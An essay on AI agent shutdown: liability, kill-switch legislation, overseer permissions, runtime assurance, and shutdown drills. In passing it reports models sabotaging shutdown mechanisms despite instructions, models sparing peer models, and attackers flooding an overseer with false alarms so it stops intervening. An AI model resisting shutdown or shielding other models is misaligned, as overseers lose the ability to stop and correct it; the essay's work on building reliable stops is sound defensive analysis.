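Suppose failing to stop the agent when the alarm is true would cost outsiders $10 million, and stopping it when the alarm is false would cost the company's customers $10 million. To minimize everyone's combined losses, the company should stop the agent if the alarm is more likely true than false. If the company must pay for all the harm to outsiders but only a tenth of its customers' losses, it will stop the agent when the probability that the alarm is true is just over 9%. If those shares are reversed, it will wait until the probability is about 91%. Making companies pay only for missed stops would therefore encourage too many wrongful stops.

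It may also be hard to decide which company should pay. If an overseer mistakenly stops a bank's agent, the bank may have set the threshold, a security company may have written the detection software and a third company may have supplied the model. The US rule for stockbrokers is clearer because it holds each broker responsible for its own automatic checks. Lawmakers could similarly hold whoever sets an overseer's rules responsible for the overseer's mistakes, and let them recover money from a supplier whose software was faulty.

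Victims can't make a claim if they don't know what happened. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga writes that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. He criticises the federal guidance for addressing AI developers but not the organisations their agents harm. The agencies do tell developers to coordinate with affected parties and to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents. Hugging Face could have used such a channel to ask OpenAI to stop its agents, but only after working out that the agents were OpenAI's.

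Customers have even fewer rights when the government orders a stop. Under the House bill, only the AI company can appeal. It has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS then has five days to answer. If DHS doesn't answer, the appeal fails. The order stays in force throughout, so a business that depends on the model could lose a week's work before DHS responds. The company can also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill gives its customers no role there. Letting customers request a narrow exemption, for example to keep a hospital service running under supervision, would protect them without suspending the whole order.

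### Who should control the switch

The main argument for giving a government the power to order a stop is that an AI company loses revenue when it stops a popular system, while outsiders bear much of the harm if the system keeps running. A government can also act when several companies each hesitate to stop because their competitors might continue.

The US government has already blocked AI models without a dedicated law. In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily cut off access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu's office calls this an awkward use of an export law and argues that the government needs clear authority and a clear process. The House bill would therefore add to the government's existing powers to block models, and rejecting it would leave those powers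 in place.

A government could abuse that power by shutting down a company that had criticised it, or by threatening to. The bill defines an incident broadly and lets DHS review its own orders. DHS must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but the bill doesn't repeat this requirement for emergency orders. It also sets no deadline for the report to Congress. A court could overturn an abusive order, but the company might lose many of its customers in the meantime.

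Kennedy's approach of leaving the switch to the developer has practical advantages. The developer has the logs, knows which agents are taking a test, can often stop one job instead of a whole model, and can act within seconds. But OpenAI had these advantages in June and still let its agents continue. A developer could also abuse the switch, for example by cutting off a customer during a business dispute and citing safety.

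An intruder who gained control of the switch could do similar damage without any legal authority. If 50,000 companies used the same model, one false shutdown order could interrupt them all. The House bill would require companies to build the switch but sets no security standard for it. DHS could include one in the voluntary shutdown standards it would have to publish under the bill.

A developer can't shut down copies of a model that other people run on their own computers. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. An order to the developer can prevent new downloads from its site but can't stop copies that people have already downloaded.

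Dividing the power to stop AI agents would limit the damage any one party could do with it. The developer could stop its own agents immediately, and the government could order a stop if the developer refused. A government order lasting longer than, say, three days could require a court's approval, given after hearing from customers as well as the developer. This would keep the first response fast while making a long shutdown harder to abuse.

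The developer could also require two people with separate credentials to approve the shutdown of an entire service, so that an intruder who stole one person's credentials could not shut it down. But the second approval takes time, and a real emergency could continue if one of the two were unreachable. Dividing authority also makes it easier for each party to assume that another will act, so the law would need to specify who must act first.

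## Which permissions an automated overseer could safely hold

The laws and bills on stopping AI systems leave companies to decide which interventions a machine may carry out by itself. Companies can get some guidance from machines that already have such authority, because their powers range from blocking one order to destroying a rocket.

### How the existing systems compare

| System | Trigger | Power | Reversible? | Human override | Known failure |
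|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's session monitor | Signs that an agent is bypassing an instruction or boundary | Pause one session | Yes | The user can resume it | Missed some low-severity misbehaviour in tests |
| OpenAI's Control Room | An order from a monitor or researcher | Cut a job off from its models | Mostly, though unsaved work may be lost | Staff can also order a stop | Programs the job started may keep running |
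| Claude Code's auto mode | A model judges an action too risky | Block that action | Yes | The user can approve it | Missed 17% of 52 overreaching actions |
| Brokers' order checks | An order exceeds a preset limit | Block the order | Yes | The broker can change the limit | Knight Capital had no adequate check on its router |
| Trading halts | Prices cross a published limit | Suspend trading for a set time | Yes, but missed trades are lost | The main exchange can extend some pauses | Repeated halts on August 24, 2015 |
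| Auto GCAS | The aircraft is about to lose its last chance to pull up | Fly one short recovery | Yes | The pilot can stop it or turn it off | Gives no protection if a subsystem it needs has failed |
| Original MCAS | One sensor shows a high angle of attack | Push the nose down repeatedly | Only if the pilots respond in time | Switches, but pilots had not learned about MCAS | Contributed to two crashes |
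| Rocket flight termination | The rocket breaks a preset rule | Destroy the rocket | No | People set the rules before launch | Starship broke up late in 2023 |
| Patriot | A computer classifies an object as a missile | Fire at it | No | Operators can veto a shot | Shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 |
| CrowdStrike's Falcon | Activity matches an attack pattern | Block a program or isolate a machine | Usually | Staff can lift the block | A faulty update crashed 8.5 million machines |

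A simple trigger was not enough to make these systems safe. MCAS relied on a single measurement, which was wrong. The damage depended more on whether people could undo the intervention in time than on how simple the trigger was. Falcon did its worst damage without blocking anything, so a company has to consider what an overseer could break as well as what it is allowed to stop.

### The permissions in rising order

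The nine permissions below are listed roughly from least to most dangerous, but the order can change with circumstances. For example, isolating a hospital's medication server could do more harm than terminating an agent that drafts newsletters.

An overseer needs permission to read an agent's tool calls, its logs and perhaps its written reasoning. Misreading them doesn't by itself stop an agent. But an intruder who took control of the overseer could see everything the agents handle, including passwords. A company can limit the damage by replacing each secret with a label in the copy of the logs it sends to the overseer, and by running the overseer on a machine that can't change the agents' systems.

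Holding an action requires a gate between the agent and its tools. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents and found that their pause, cancel and timeout functions did not reliably stop actions already under way. An external gate blocked every failure he measured and added about a millisecond to each change the agent made, but it works only if every action passes through it. A wrongful hold delays one action, but a compromised gate could block every action or let harmful ones through. Each hold should therefore cover one action and alert a person if that action is urgent. If nobody responds before the hold expires, the gate should refuse the action.

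To pause an agent, the overseer needs control of the harness or of the system that schedules jobs. A mistaken pause wastes time and may cause a missed deadline, and an intruder who controlled the overseer could pause every agent in the company. A cap on the number of pauses per hour limits the damage, provided the overseer pages staff when it reaches the cap. A time limit on the pause itself is riskier, because the agent could restart before anyone has reviewed the pause. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes latched systems, which keep control until a separate release condition is met, from unlatched ones, which return control as soon as the danger signal disappears. A pause for suspected misconduct should be latched. If nobody reviews it within an hour, the system should call a second person instead of restarting the agent.

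Revoking credentials or model access requires authority over the service that issues them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking a credential should also invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. This stops more of the harmful activity but makes a mistake more disruptive. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends a "suspended" state between active and retired, so an agent can lose access without losing its identity or audit records. Alternatively, the company can issue credentials that last only 15 minutes and let the overseer refuse to renew them. The overseer then doesn't need the power to revoke credentials, but a harmful agent may keep its access for up to 15 minutes.

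Isolating an agent requires control of the network and can cut off people and services that share the agent's machine. A captured overseer could use that control to disconnect the whole company. The overseer should therefore isolate one machine at a time, leave engineers a separate connection for repairs, and require a second signal before it isolates anything that other services depend on. The second signal should come from a different method than the first. *GURU* (2026) notes that the main concern about shared failures in nuclear plants' digital controls is software faults common to every identical copy. A network meter that records how much data has left the machine would therefore be a more useful second signal than another copy of the same monitor.

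To roll back an agent's changes, an overseer needs permission to overwrite live data, so a rollback can also erase legitimate changes. Suppose an agent made 50 bad changes to a shop's database in the past hour, while customers placed 2,000 orders. Restoring the whole database to its state an hour ago would remove both the bad changes and the orders. An overseer could safely roll back an agent's private workspace without human approval. Before rolling back shared data, it should save the current state so that staff can undo a mistaken rollback, then wait for a person to confirm.

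Termination requires the power to end processes, and can destroy unsaved work and evidence. It can also leave the agent's sub-agents running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that an agent pass the shutdown signal on to its sub-agents, and that sub-agents have a time limit so that any left behind shut down by themselves. An overseer should terminate an agent without approval only if serious harm would continue despite a pause, and it should save the logs elsewhere first.

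Deleting an agent requires permission to erase its files and records. Deleting a stopped agent prevents very little further harm, so there is no reason to hurry. A wrongful deletion may be permanent, and a captured overseer could use this power to hide what it had done. Two people should approve each deletion, and the system should keep a recoverable copy for several days.

The most dangerous permission is to act on outsiders' systems. If an agent copied private files to another company's server, an overseer might be able to log in and erase them. But the server's owner hasn't agreed to this, and the overseer could delete the wrong files or destroy evidence the owner needs. If OpenAI's overseer had tried to repair the damage at Hugging Face, Hugging Face might have taken it for another attack. The overseer should therefore only notify the owner, or use a cancellation service the owner has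 set up for this purpose. But cooperation can be slow to arrange. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives the example of the Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers had to work together to contain it, and nobody could force them to take part.

### When to stop at once

The comparison used for OpenAI's monitors, between the harm from waiting and the cost of a wrongful stop, can also take account of how long a person needs to decide. Let *h* be the harm per minute if the alarm is true, and *T* the number of minutes until a person decides. A wrongful stop costs *c* per minute, plus an irreversible cost *F*, such as lost work. With *p* again the probability that the alarm is true, stopping at once is better on average than calling a person and leaving the agent running if:

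*p* × *h* × *T* > (1 − *p*) × (*c* × *T* + *F*)

The left side is the expected harm while the person decides, and the right side is the expected loss from stopping a harmless agent until the person releases it.

Suppose 1% of alarms are true, a harmful agent does $1,000 of damage a minute, an idle agent costs $5 a minute, and a person takes 30 minutes to respond. Waiting for the person then causes an expected $300 of damage per alarm. If the stop is fully reversible, stopping the agent immediately has an expected cost of $148.50 from false alarms, so the overseer should stop it. If a wrongful stop also destroys $1,000 of work, that expected cost rises to $1,138.50, and the overseer should call a person instead.

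When *F* is zero, *T* cancels out, and stopping is worthwhile whenever *p* exceeds *c* / (*h* + *c*), which is about 0.5% in this example. A slower human response then increases the amounts at stake but doesn't affect whether stopping is worthwhile. When *F* is above zero, the decision also depends on *T*. With $1,000 of work at risk, stopping at once is worthwhile only if a person would take more than about 196 minutes to respond. An overseer could therefore reasonably have more authority at night, when nobody is available, than during office hours.

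The formula also shows why a pause should come before termination. If the pause has halted the harm, *h* is zero, so terminating the agent right away would prevent no further harm and could only add costs. But suppose the paused agent has left a program running that does $100 of damage a minute, and termination would end it at the cost of $1,000 of work. Over 30 minutes, termination is worthwhile if *p* is 50%, because it prevents an expected $1,500 of harm at an expected cost of $500. If *p* is 1%, it prevents an expected $30 of harm at an expected cost of $990, so a person should decide.

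As a general rule, an overseer can act alone if its intervention is reversible, affects only the agents under suspicion and doesn't endanger anyone who depends on them. It should take an irreversible step alone only if every milder step would let serious harm continue and the irreversible step's expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. Otherwise, a person should decide.

The calculation assumes that the stop works at once. If it failed against half of the harmful agents but always worked on harmless ones, the expected benefit in the first example would fall from $300 to $150, barely more than the cost. The calculation also assumes that the person decides correctly. Someone who mistakes a harmful agent for a harmless one would also release it from a pause, so the mistake makes both options worse. The calculation doesn't apply when a single act does all the harm.

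Often nobody knows *p*, but the company can work out how high *p* would have to be to justify a stop and compare that with its records. If staff have reviewed 200 similar alarms and none was true, they can be about 95% confident that *p* is below 1.5%. In the example, the irreversible stop needs a *p* of about 3.7%, so the overseer shouldn't make it alone. The reversible stop needs only 0.5%, which the records don't rule out, so the company could keep pausing agents while it gathers more data. For a new kind of alarm with no record, the overseer should use only reversible interventions.

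### Simplex and runtime assurance

Engineers have long used simple, well-tested software to supervise software that is too complex to verify, meaning that no one can show it always meets its requirements. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this with two programs that sort a list. One is slow but verified, and the other is fast but may contain mistakes. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, remove or change any. It then checks that the list is in order, which is much easier than sorting it. If the fast program gets the order wrong or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list.

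The Simplex architecture applies this approach to machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a complex, high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which one is in charge. According to Sha, the monitor only has to check that the safe controller could still recover from the result of the complex controller's command. The monitor often can't tell whether that command is the best one. The Boeing 777, for example, has a complex flight controller and a simpler one based on the older 747's. The complex controller should keep the aircraft within the range the simpler one can handle.

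Runtime assurance is the broader name for systems that check a controller's commands during operation and override unsafe ones. Auto GCAS is an example in which the unverified controller is a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues emphasise that a system can be within its limits and already be doomed. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't crashed, but it can't stop in time. Its stopping distance is:

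distance = *v*² / (2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed and *a* is the braking deceleration. At 100 miles per hour, with a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about 125 metres to stop, so the monitor has to start braking at least that far from the wall.

This approach is attractive for AI because developers could, in principle, replace the complex part without verifying the safety mechanism again. But *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that nobody had stated precisely when developers can do this, and that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the necessary conditions. A company that gives its agent a new model therefore can't assume the old safety case still holds.

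### Whether Simplex works for language-model agents

Simplex needs a limit that the monitor can check and a safe alternative it can switch to. Some agents' tasks have both. In *GURU*, which applies Simplex to engineering and operations, AI agents propose solutions, established algorithms can take over, and a rules engine decides between them. The safe controller may not need to be fully verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace that verification. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s without collisions, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

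Many agent tasks have no such limit. A monitor can calculate whether an aircraft will hit a hill, but no formula determines whether an email reveals a company's secrets. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting these methods to language models an open question, because an agent can fail through faulty reasoning without any hardware fault or explicit code error. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate that reviews agents' changes to cloud systems. The gate can strictly enforce the review procedure, but the judgement about whether a change is safe remains probabilistic. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that no single layer of checks can be adequate, because an action's safety can depend on information available only at a later step.

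Predicting an agent's behavior may help even if the predictions aren't guaranteed to be right. Perez cites an experiment in which a simple monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. That would often leave time to pause the agent. But the monitor missed about one violation in 19, so it couldn't serve as the verified component that Simplex requires.

Sha's test of whether the system could recover from a command is easier to apply to AI agents. A simple program could block any deletion unless a recent backup existed somewhere the agent couldn't reach, without judging whether the deletion was sensible. It would have blocked the deletion at PocketOS, where the recent backups were on the same volume as the database. It couldn't make sending out private files safe, because a backup can't undo a disclosure. Simplex is therefore a good model for guarding against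 data loss and excessive spending, but a poor one for detecting theft or deception.

### Services that stopping would endanger

Doing nothing is usually the safe alternative for an agent, but it can be dangerous if other things depend on the agent. Perez compares the problem to a chemical plant, where cutting the power suddenly can cause an explosion or a toxic leak, so operators have to shut the plant down in a fixed order until it reaches a defined safe state. Even escalators have a gentle stop for ordinary use and an abrupt emergency stop that can injure riders.

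Before an agent starts work, its operator should decide what the safe state is and how to reach it. An agent that cools a building full of servers could hand control to an ordinary thermostat. An agent that transfers money should finish or cancel the current transfer, because stopping halfway could leave $500 withdrawn from one account but not added to the other. If no safe state exists, the operator shouldn't let the agent run that service without a person or a simpler system ready to take over.

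Auto GCAS also has periods when it must not intervene, such as landing and aerial refuelling. An overseer could have similar exceptions, for example while an agent is moving a database between servers. But a misbehaving agent could use such an exception to avoid being stopped, so a system other than the agent should grant it and end it after a short time. During the exception, the overseer should still stop the agent if it takes harmful actions unrelated to the protected task.

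### Stopping without starting

An overseer is less dangerous if it can stop agents but can't start them. Someone who took control of it could then cause an outage but couldn't launch new agents or release one that staff had paused. The drawback is that any agent it stops by mistake stays down until a person restarts it. Companies can reduce this delay by letting a separate system restart some agents, but that system should first check that the original problem is gone.

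The overseer also shouldn't change its own rules. If it could, an overseer inclined to spare another model, as some models were in the peer-preservation experiments, could raise its alarm threshold or exempt that model without breaking any rule. It could propose changes for people to approve, but waiting for approval would slow its response to new attacks. A compromise is to let it choose between settings people have tested in advance. Auto GCAS offers pilots two such settings, one with smaller safety margins for low-level flight. An overseer could switch to its stricter setting on its own but need approval to switch back.

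Limits on an overseer are useless if it can widen its own access. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests "meta-permissions", which govern the permissions that one agent may grant to another. An overseer's meta-permissions should not let it grant any access to itself or anyone else. Its credentials should come from a service that it can't control.

### Who watches the overseer

Simple checks can monitor an overseer without a second AI model, which would itself need monitoring. Hobbs and colleagues describe checking that a component still sends "heartbeat" signals, which show that it is running, and that data stay within a reasonable range. Similar checks could count how many times the overseer stops agents each hour and raise an alarm if the number jumped or fell to zero. Staff could also plant 100 test cases a week. If the overseer usually caught 90 and suddenly caught 70, staff would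 know that something had changed.

Attackers have good reason to target a safety system. Perez recounts how, in 2017, investigators found malware in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, which were meant to bring the plant to a safe state. The malware's makers had designed it to reprogram those controllers, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An overseer's logs should therefore go to a store that it can add to but not edit, so that an intruder who takes over the overseer can't erase the evidence.

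People also need a way to switch off a faulty overseer. Pilots trusted Auto GCAS more because they could turn it off. The agents should have no access to the switch, and staff under pressure to finish the agents' work shouldn't control it alone. While the overseer is off, the most dangerous agents should pause, and the others should lose the permissions they could use to do serious harm.

### Deliberately triggered stops

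An attacker may want the overseer to stop harmless agents. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that attackers can provoke false alarms in AI safety filters and so block legitimate users. A competitor could use such an attack to interrupt a company's business, or an intruder could use it to distract the security team.

False alarms can also weaken the overseer. Suppose it raises 50 alarms a week and one is true, so *p* is 2%. If an attacker provokes 450 more, *p* falls to 0.2%, below the 0.5% needed to justify a pause in the earlier example. An overseer that adjusted its own threshold would then stop intervening, and the attacker could begin the real attack. Staff should investigate a sudden surge in alarms as a possible attack, and calculate *p* separately for each source so that false alarms from one don't lower *p* for the others.

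False orders are a separate danger. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. The system that carries out a stop should therefore check who sent the order and whether that sender is allowed to stop that particular agent.

However, making a stop harder to trigger can also keep people from using it in an emergency. Washington's transit authority once avoided drawing attention to its escalators' emergency buttons because it feared pranks. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. A company can avoid this dilemma by letting any employee request a short pause of one agent and requiring stronger proof for anything larger.

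### Shutdown drills

Companies can't know that a stop works until they have tried it. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop might have helped against an agent, operators usually lacked the technical ability to stop it, not the authority. These findings depend on the models' judgement and on which incidents people report, but they suggest that many operators would discover only in an emergency that they couldn't stop an agent.

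Homeland Security News Wire recommends a "stand-down drill", in which the organisation tells agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access and stopped acting. The agents should be working as a team during the drill, because stopping one may leave the others running. The drill should also test controls outside the model. In experiments that Perez cites, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when researchers had told them to allow the shutdown.

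In each drill, staff should record how long the stop took, what kept running, whether dependent services stayed safe and how long the restart took. They should start in a test environment, because a drill on live systems can cause an outage. But only a live drill can reveal a forgotten credential or a service that nobody knew depended on the agent.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that a shutdown system is reliable. After 12 monthly drills without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level. After 365 daily drills without a failure, that upper limit would fall below 1%. A company could therefore stop one harmless test agent automatically every day and rehearse a full shutdown several times a year. The daily test would show whether the basic mechanism still worked after each software update, and the full rehearsals would test large teams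 of agents and the people in charge.

People need practice as well. In February 2026, an escalator at a Boston-area station trapped a man, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button. He later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. The response was faster without any improvement to the button, but one comparison can't show that the campaign was the reason.
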